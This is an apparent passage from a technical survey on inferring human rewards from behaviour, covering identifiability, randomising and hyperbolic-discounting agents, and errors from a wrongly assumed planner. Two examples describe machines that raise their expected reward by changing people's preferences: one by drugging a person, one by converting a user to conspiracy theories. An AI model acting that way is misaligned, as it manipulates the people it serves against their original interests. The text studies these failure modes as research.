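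In their model, a person's feedback is a weighted sum of the features they believe are present, and the weights are the rewards. Suppose there are two features, "grasps the ball" and "is near the ball". If the rater believes both are present in the misleading video and gives it a score of 1, we can infer only that the two rewards add up to 1. If the rater also gives 0 to a video shot from the side, in which the hand is clearly near the ball but not holding it, the reward for being near the ball must be 0 and the reward for grasping it must be 1. We can then correct the misleading video's score to 0, because the hand in it is near the ball but not grasping it.

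Lang and Forré prove a general condition under which this works. The feedback leaves a real ambiguity if some change to the rewards would not affect any of the feedback but would alter the true value of something the machine could do. The ambiguity disappears if the feature combinations that the rater believes occurred across all the videos can be added and subtracted to produce every combination that can really occur. In the example, the side view supplied the missing combination.

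The proof assumes that we know everything about how the rater forms judgements except the rewards, so the planner is again assumed. A different account of the rater's beliefs could explain the same scores with opposite rewards. Lang and Forré also describe a trivial account with a single feature, "goodness", which fits any rater but presupposes the answer. This account closely resembles the degenerate pairs.

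Since nobody can write down a real person's beliefs exactly, they show that a richer model is enough, provided it can represent everything the true one can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from the internal features of a large AI model, if those features can be translated into the rater's concepts in a way that also accounts for the rater's mistakes. They have not tested this proposal in experiments, and anyone who tries it will have to establish what the internal features mean, as with Alice's variables.

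### When the preferences change

All these methods infer a single reward, but people change what they want, and a machine can cause the change. Armstrong and Mindermann work out what this could mean for a machine that is nearly certain of someone's reward. Suppose the person already gets the maximum return of 4. A drug would make them want only to press a nearby button, which would bring a return of 10 under the new reward and 3.95 under the old one. If the machine assigns a probability of just 1% to the new reward being the right one for the drugged person, it expects 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 3.95 = 4.01 from using the drug, slightly more than from leaving the person alone. A machine without this doubt would still gain by taking control of anyone who pursued their own reward imperfectly.

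Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, remove the problem of inference by assuming that we know what a person would want in every state of mind and how a machine's actions move the person from one to another. They call such a problem *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best by the standards of every state of mind the person could reach.

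In the main example, a system can show a user conspiracy theories. The first exposure is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a believer, and each later exposure is then worth 100. A system that adds up his rewards as he experiences them will convert him whenever the interaction lasts more than two steps. A system that uses only his initial reward will leave him alone, but if he is already a believer at the start, it will keep him one.

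Most readers will feel that the user's original preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues point out that this feeling comes from the story and not from the mathematics, because a different story with the same structure can make the influence look desirable. Suppose a child hates music lessons at first and later treasures them. The states, actions, transitions and rewards could be identical to those in the user's case, yet many people would side with the child's later preferences. The right answer may therefore be unidentifiable from the structure of the problem alone, even when every reward is known.

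Sometimes neither set of preferences seems clearly right to follow. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, but would dislike being one. They compare eight rules for deciding which preferences a machine should serve. Each rule either gives the machine a reason to influence people in ways they may not want, or is so cautious that the machine may do nothing in many situations.

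## Results since 2021 for an assumed planner, and the cost of assuming the wrong one

Learning a planner from data is hard, and most theoretical work since 2021 assumes one instead, usually an agent that randomises. Such an agent takes an action less often the more it would lose by taking it, so its behaviour shows how much worse each action is than the best one, whereas an optimal agent's behaviour shows only which action is best.

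### The rewards that fit a randomising agent

Cao and colleagues study an *entropy-regularised* agent, which maximises its expected discounted reward plus a bonus at each step for being unpredictable. The bonus is λ times the *entropy* of its choice in that state, −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s), which is zero if the agent always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. A larger λ therefore makes the agent more random. It differs slightly from the noisily rational agent described earlier, which chooses as if it would behave optimally from the next step on. The entropy-regularised agent expects to keep randomising and counts the future bonuses.

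Let v(s) be the highest total the agent can expect from state s, bonuses included, and let Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)]. In each state the agent chooses the probabilities that maximise

Σ π(a | s) [Q(s, a) − λ log π(a | s)].

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, so the expression in brackets must be the same for every action. Its average is v(s), so each of these equal numbers is v(s) too. Replacing Q by its definition and rearranging gives

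r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

Every compatible reward therefore has this form. Cao and colleagues also prove the converse, that any function v gives a compatible reward. If we define r by the formula and suppose that the next state is worth v(s′), then the agent's best choice now is π and the current state is worth v(s). So v solves the agent's planning problem, and it is the only solution. To see why, suppose the agent's values were different from v, and take the state where they exceed v the most. The excess there can only come from later states, and discounting multiplies it by γ < 1, so the largest excess cannot be above zero. The same argument shows that the smallest cannot be below zero.

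For an optimal agent, the corresponding formula contained an unknown shortfall for every action not taken, and the observer knew only that it was not negative. Here the observed probabilities determine that term exactly, and only v(s), one number per state, remains free.

In the three-state example, an agent with the reward (0, 0.3, 1) and λ = 0.5 moves from A 82% of the time and from B 73% of the time. All four rewards below produce exactly these percentages.

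| v(A), v(B), v(C) | Stay in A | Move from A | Stay in B | Move from B | Stay in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.61, 9.46, 10 (the true values) | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 0 | −0.86 | −0.10 | −0.65 | −0.16 | 0 |
| 8.61, 6.46, 0 | 0 | 2.7 | 0 | 6.3 | 0 |
| 0, 10, 0 | −0.86 | −9.10 | 0.35 | 9.84 | 0 |

The second row sets v to zero everywhere. Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum-entropy methods in effect make v constant, which amounts to assuming the demonstrator is short-sighted.

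Economists met the same ambiguity earlier. Skalse and colleagues point to an extensive literature on identifiability in dynamic discrete choice, a model for which they cite Rust (1994). The third row removes this ambiguity as economists do, with one restriction per state, here that staying earns zero reward. The agent's preference for B and C then appears as a reward for moving there. An extra 0.3 per step forever, starting one step from now, is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and an extra 0.7 is worth 6.3.

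The choice among these rewards starts to matter when the environment changes. Suppose moving from A now leads straight to C. Under the true reward, moving at once has a value of 9 and staying has a value of 0. Under the reward in the last row, moving gives −9.10 and C gives 0, while staying in A for ever gives a total of −8.61. A machine planning with that reward would stay in A and get a true value of 0 instead of 9. Cao and colleagues take their motivation from the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people change their decision rules when policy changes, so a model of their old behaviour cannot predict how they will respond.

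### Rewards that depend only on the state

Ng and Russell's original setting, in which the reward depends only on the state, is much easier for the observer if the agent randomises. In each state, staying and moving must then have the same reward, and the formula turns this into an equation for v. For A it is

0.9 × [v(B) − v(A)] = 0.5 × log(0.82/0.18),

so B is worth 0.85 more than A. The same calculation in B makes C worth 0.54 more than B. Putting these differences back into the formula shows that the reward in B is 0.3 above the reward in A, and the reward in C is 0.7 above the reward in B. The observer has recovered (0, 0.3, 1) up to a constant from a single environment. An optimal agent in the same environment left almost a third of the cube of possible rewards standing and did not even show whether A or B was better.

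The recovery depends on knowing λ, since behaviour alone does not fix the scale. It also depends on how the environment's states are connected. Cao and colleagues call two states linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from some common state. In a deterministic environment, a single policy identifies a state reward up to a constant exactly when chains of these links connect all the states. The example meets this condition because the agent can reach A or B from A, and B or C from B. The condition fails for a commuter who alternates at each step between one of several homes and one of several workplaces, because no state leads to both a home and a workplace. At a discount factor of 0.9, adding 9 to the reward of every home and subtracting 10 from that of every workplace would not change the commuter's behaviour.

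### Fixing the reward with a second environment

When the reward may also depend on the action, the observer needs more data. If the same agent, or another with the same reward, acts in a second environment with different transition probabilities or a different discount factor, the formula gives two expressions for each r(s, a), which must be equal. This yields one linear equation for every state-action pair, with the two value functions as unknowns. If these equations determine the value functions up to a constant, they also determine the reward up to a constant.

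Cao and colleagues state the condition for this in a form that is hard to check. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) replace it with an equivalent test that a computer can run. For each action a, they place the matrices I − γ₁P_a and I − γ₂P′_a side by side, where P_a and P′_a hold the transition probabilities in the two environments, and then stack the results for all the actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2S − 1, where S is the number of states. The rank counts the independent equations for the 2S unknown values, and it cannot reach 2S because adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour.

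With three states, the rank must be 5. The original environment can be paired with any of the following.

| Second environment | Rank | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Moving from B works half the time | 4 | a constant, and the value of A relative to B and C |
| The door from B to C closes, but the agent can still push at it | 4 | a constant, and the value of A relative to B and C |
| Moving from A and moving from B each work half the time | 5 | a constant |
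| Same moves, discount factor of 0.5 | 5 | a constant |

A change at B's door gives no information about the value of A, so a second environment has to differ from the first in enough places. Changing the discount factor affects every state. Rolland and colleagues show that when the two environments differ only in their discount factor, the test reduces to the condition under which a single policy identifies a state-only reward. The three-state environment therefore either meets both conditions or fails both.

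These results are compatible with the earlier one that no change in transition probabilities can reveal potential shaping, because they assume that the reward depends only on the state and action. A shaping term also depends on the next state, so if moving from B starts to fail half the time, the average shaping term for that action changes. An observer who assumes that r(s, a) is the same in both environments will notice. If the reward may depend on the next state, the shaped reward fits both environments, and only a change in the discount factor can reveal the shaping.

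Passing the test does not guarantee a good estimate from real data. Suppose moving from A and moving from B each fail with probability q in the second environment. To find the difference in value between B and C, the observer must divide a combination of observed log probabilities by 0.9q. The divisor is 0.45 if moves fail half the time and 0.009 if they fail once in a hundred, so the same sampling error in the combination produces an error fifty times as large in the estimate when failures are rarer. Rolland and colleagues also warn that the rank is very sensitive to small errors, so a test on estimated transition probabilities may mislead.

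Cao and colleagues tried the method on a random problem with ten states, five actions and λ = 1. They fitted a reward to the agent's exact policy at a discount factor of 0.95, from six different starting points. Each fit reproduced the policy almost perfectly but got the reward wrong. When they added the agent's policy at a discount factor of 0.25, all six fits recovered the reward up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large. This confirms the theory when there is no sampling error and the two discount factors are far apart. It doesn't show how well the method would work with a few hundred observations of two people whose discount factors are almost equal.

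A deadline can take the place of a second environment. With one step left, the agent's choice reflects only the immediate reward and the terminal reward, while its earlier choices depend on progressively more future rewards. Kim and colleagues analysed this case for deterministic environments in 2021, and Cao and colleagues extended the analysis to random ones. The reward must not change over time, and the observer must know the terminal reward. If the agent can wait in its starting state and reach every other state within d steps, a deterministic task of d + 1 steps is long enough, which is three steps in the three-state example.

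Cao and colleagues also consider a continuous problem with real-valued states and actions and a reward that is quadratic in both. One agent's policy leaves two numbers in the reward undetermined, besides the constant. Observing two agents with different discount factors always determines those two numbers.

But some rewards remain hidden however many agents we watch. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments with an *exogenous variable*, such as the weather, whose next value depends only on its current one. Someone who gets 5 extra units of reward on sunny days acts exactly like someone who doesn't, because neither can change the weather. This ambiguity does no harm as long as nobody can affect the variable. An investor's preferences about the level of the stock market are hidden in the same way, but they would matter if a machine trading for that investor were big enough to move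 the market.

### Which kinds of data leave the least ambiguity

Skalse and colleagues work out exactly what several sources of evidence, including demonstrations, leave undetermined about a reward when the data are unlimited and the environment is fixed. They let the reward depend on the next state, which adds another ambiguity. If an action can lead to two states, raising the reward for one and lowering it for the other can leave the action's average reward unchanged.

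| Source | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of records of any length | only the reward for impossible transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | shaping with equal potential in all starting states, and unreachable transitions |
| Choices between gambles over complete runs | the same, and the scale |
| Policy of a noisily rational or entropy-regularised agent | shaping, and how the reward is divided among next states |
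| Policy of an optimal agent who randomises among all its best actions | any change that keeps the same actions best |

One source is better than another if it distinguishes every pair of rewards that the other distinguishes, and at least one more. By this measure, noisy comparisons are better than perfectly accurate ones. Suppose people compare one step in C with one step in B. An accurate judge always prefers C, which shows only that C is better. A judge who errs in the standard way, with β = 1, prefers C 67% of the time, and from this percentage an observer can calculate that the reward for C is 0.7 higher. Skalse and colleagues caution that the advantage depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data. If the judge's errors came from boredom, the observer would still infer a gap in reward from the percentage, even though the percentage would not measure one.

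Some data sources cannot be ranked by ambiguity, because each determines something about the reward that the other does not. For example, choices between gambles reveal how the reward is divided among next states but not its scale, while a noisily rational policy reveals the scale, if β is known, but not the division. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two such sources always leaves less ambiguity than either alone. They add that most sources seem to leave similar ambiguities within one environment, so observing people in several environments may help more than combining several kinds of data from one.

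If a machine only needs the best policy in the same environment, nearly every source of data is good enough. The exception is accurate comparisons, which may reveal only the order of the options. If every record lasts one step, rewards of (0, 0.3, 1) and (0, 0.6, 1) for A, B and C produce the same answer to every comparison. But an even chance of A or C is worth 0.5, which is better than B under the first reward and worse under the second.

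A machine that cannot find the best policy needs more information about the reward, because it has to choose among imperfect policies. Observing a noisily rational policy is still enough, since all the rewards that fit it rank every policy in that environment identically. But rewards that fit an optimal policy can rank the other policies differently. For example, (0, 0.3, 1) and (0.5, 0, 1) both make going to C the best choice, but the first ranks stopping in B above staying in A and the second ranks it below. Skalse and Abate prove that an optimal policy leaves this kind of ambiguity in all but the most trivial environments.

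### When the data can refute the assumed planner

All these results assume a planner, but a perfect fit to behaviour in one environment is no evidence that the assumption is right. Cao and colleagues prove that, for any policy that gives every action some probability, there is a reward for which an entropy-regularised agent would follow it. Skalse and Abate note that the same is true of the noisily rational model. So if a person chose by the phase of the moon, with a different nonzero probability for every action in every state, both models would still fit perfectly.

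Observing behaviour in several environments can test the model, because the same reward must then fit more probabilities. Cao and colleagues' theorem states that a reward that fits both agents "either does not exist, or is identified up to addition of a constant". With ten states and five actions, two environments supply 80 independent probabilities, and the reward has 49 unknowns, ignoring the constant. In a suitable pair of environments, this leaves 31 equations to check the model. In the three-state example, two environments supply only four probabilities for four unknowns, so a reward can still be found to fit any behaviour, and the observer would need a third environment to check the model.

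Restricting the reward also lets the observer test the model. Suppose an agent can move between two states, A and B, or stay where it is, and its reward depends only on the state. Its preference for being in B next must then be equally strong from A and from B. If it goes from A to B three times out of four but stays in B only half the time, no state-only reward fits its behaviour, and the observer can reject the model after watching the agent in one environment.

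Such a test can expose a wrong assumption about, for example, an agent that has the reward (0, 0.3, 1) and treats the chance of landing in A as half what it is. Amin and Singh's gambles could not expose this mistake when the agent never made random errors. Suppose instead that it chooses noisily, with β = 0.5, between staying in B for good and a gamble that puts it permanently in A or C. As the chance of A rises, its willingness to gamble falls only half as fast as it should. An observer who assumes correct beliefs concludes that A is only half as far below C as it really is, and infers the reward (0.5, 0.3, 1). Under this reward, the agent would choose A 73% of the time when given a direct choice between a lifetime in A and one in B. It actually chooses A 18% of the time, so the observer can tell that something is wrong.

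The observer cannot tell from the failure whether the beliefs are false, the noise has a different form, or the agent enjoys gambling for its own sake. The last explanation brings back the difficulty that Armstrong and Mindermann described, because a reward that may depend on the action can account for many errors. Someone who stays where they are 80% of the time out of habit behaves, in every environment, like someone who likes staying. The reversed planner-reward pair also passes every test that the original passes. Observing more environments can refute a planner only if no fixed preference would produce the same errors.

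### Planner errors that do no harm

If we cannot be sure of the planner, it helps to know which mistakes about it matter. Skalse and Abate's general answer is that an error is harmless if it has the same effect as replacing the reward with an equivalent one. This criterion leads to very different results for different planners and purposes.

| Assumed planner | Errors that still give the right best policies | Errors that still rank all policies correctly |
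|---|---|---|
| Optimal | none | none |
| Noisily rational | any, if the agent gives every action some probability and its best actions the highest | a wrong β |
| Entropy-regularised | no simple description | a wrong λ |

The middle row shows the most encouraging result. Suppose an agent takes the best action 60% of the time whether the stakes are large or small. An observer who wrongly assumes the agent is noisily rational will misjudge how much it cares about each choice. But the inferred reward will still have the right best policy, because the observer only needs to find the most frequent action in each state. β can also vary from one reward to another, since a person may be careful about some goals and careless about others. The inferred ranking of policies is still correct as long as the same β applies to all the choices made under a given reward.

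By contrast, an agent who stays in B out of habit on 80% of occasions violates the condition, since its most frequent action is not its best one. Even an unbiased agent can violate it. An entropy-regularised agent with the reward (0, 0.3, 1) and λ = 2 leaves B only 34% of the time, because C offers only one action and therefore no bonus for randomising. An observer who assumed the agent was noisily rational would conclude that it prefers to stay in B. Both models are standard, and many papers treat either one as a reasonable description of human error.

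Ng and Russell assumed that the agent is optimal, as did Amin and Singh. The top row counts against that assumption, which is safe only if the agent is optimal and shows the observer every action that ties for best.

All the guarantees in the table apply to the environment where the observer watched the agent. As the sticking door example showed, none of them holds after the transition probabilities change if the reward may depend on the next state, even when the observer assumed exactly the right planner.

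### Small errors can be costly too

Skalse and Abate prove that a nearly correct planner can still yield a very wrong reward. They define a small error as one that never changes the predicted policy by more than some small amount δ. A planner is robust to all such errors if and only if very different rewards always lead to policies more than δ apart. They show that no continuous planner has this property, and both of the standard noisy planners are continuous.

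The problem arises when preferences are very weak. Take the reward (0, 0.0003, 0.001), a thousandth of the usual one, and its negative. A noisily rational agent with β = 1 leaves B 50.02% of the time under the first reward and 49.84% of the time under the second. The two rewards rank outcomes in opposite orders, yet an error of a fifth of a percentage point is enough to mistake one for the other. Even an observer who assumed exactly the right planner would need to watch about 330,000 choices in B for this difference to reach two standard errors.

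Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof involves only rewards close to zero, which real people are unlikely to have, and they suggest that observers could rule out such rewards in advance. That seems reasonable for a person's overall goals, but less reasonable for the many matters on which people are almost indifferent, although a mistake about those matters also does them little harm.

Mistakes about the environment are more worrying, because strong preferences don't protect against them. Skalse and Abate prove that an error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, can lead to a reward with the wrong best policy. Suppose the agent's discount factor is 0.9 and the observer plans with 0.89. Shaping the reward with a potential of 1,000 in B doesn't change the agent's behaviour at 0.9, so the shaped reward fits that behaviour as well as the true one does.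 At 0.89 the shaping terms no longer cancel, and every step that ends in B earns an extra (0.9 − 0.89) × 1,000 = 10. A machine planning with this reward would settle in B for ever. Their results also imply that, with either kind of mistake, the inferred reward can't be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one on their scale, where 0 means equivalent and 1 means opposite.

These worst cases depend on rewards that an observer may have good reason to exclude. In the three-state example, suppose the reward depends only on the state and λ is 0.5. If the agent's discount factor is 0.9 but the observer assumes 0.5, the observer recovers a reward with the canonical form (0, 0.46, 1). This overrates B, whose true value is 0.3, but still ranks the states correctly despite the large error in the discount factor. Restrictions on the reward can therefore limit the error caused by assuming the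 wrong planner, provided the restrictions are true.

According to Skalse and Abate, simulations by Chan and colleagues confirmed that assuming the wrong planner can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrink as the assumed planner becomes more accurate. Skalse and Abate also cite 2020 work in which Freedman and colleagues found that an observer's mistakes about which options a person had were sometimes catastrophic. For example, if the door from B to C was locked but the observer thought it was open, the observer could mistake the agent's staying in B for a preference for B.

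### Agents that discount hyperbolically

The formula for compatible rewards assumes that the agent discounts by the same factor at every step, but psychologists have found that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) extend the noisily rational model to such agents. They find that the agent's behaviour is not enough to identify the best policy, even in the environment where it was observed, although it is enough when the discount factor is constant.

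In their gym example, a person can buy a membership for a reward of −1 or go home for 0. After buying, they can exercise for −16 and then enjoy the benefits for 30, or go home. With k = 1, rewards one and two steps away are divided by 2 and 3. At the start, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person buys. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home. The difficulty begins with reversals like this one, which any discounting rule other than a constant factor per step can produce.

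A second person has rewards of 1 for buying, −1 for exercising and 0 for the benefits. This person likes owning a membership card and gets no benefit from exercise. If both people are naive planners, buying is again worth 1 at the start and going home 0. At the gym, exercising is again worth −1 and going home 0. The two people therefore behave identically, and even make each random error equally often.

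They need opposite help. By the standards each had at the start, the first person should exercise, which raises the value of the plan from −1 to 1, while the second should go home, because exercising would lower it from 1 to 0.5. This could not happen with a constant discount factor, since a person who preferred to go home on reaching the gym would have preferred it from the start. Even an observer who knows exactly how they both plan and watches them forever in this environment cannot tell which of them should exercise.
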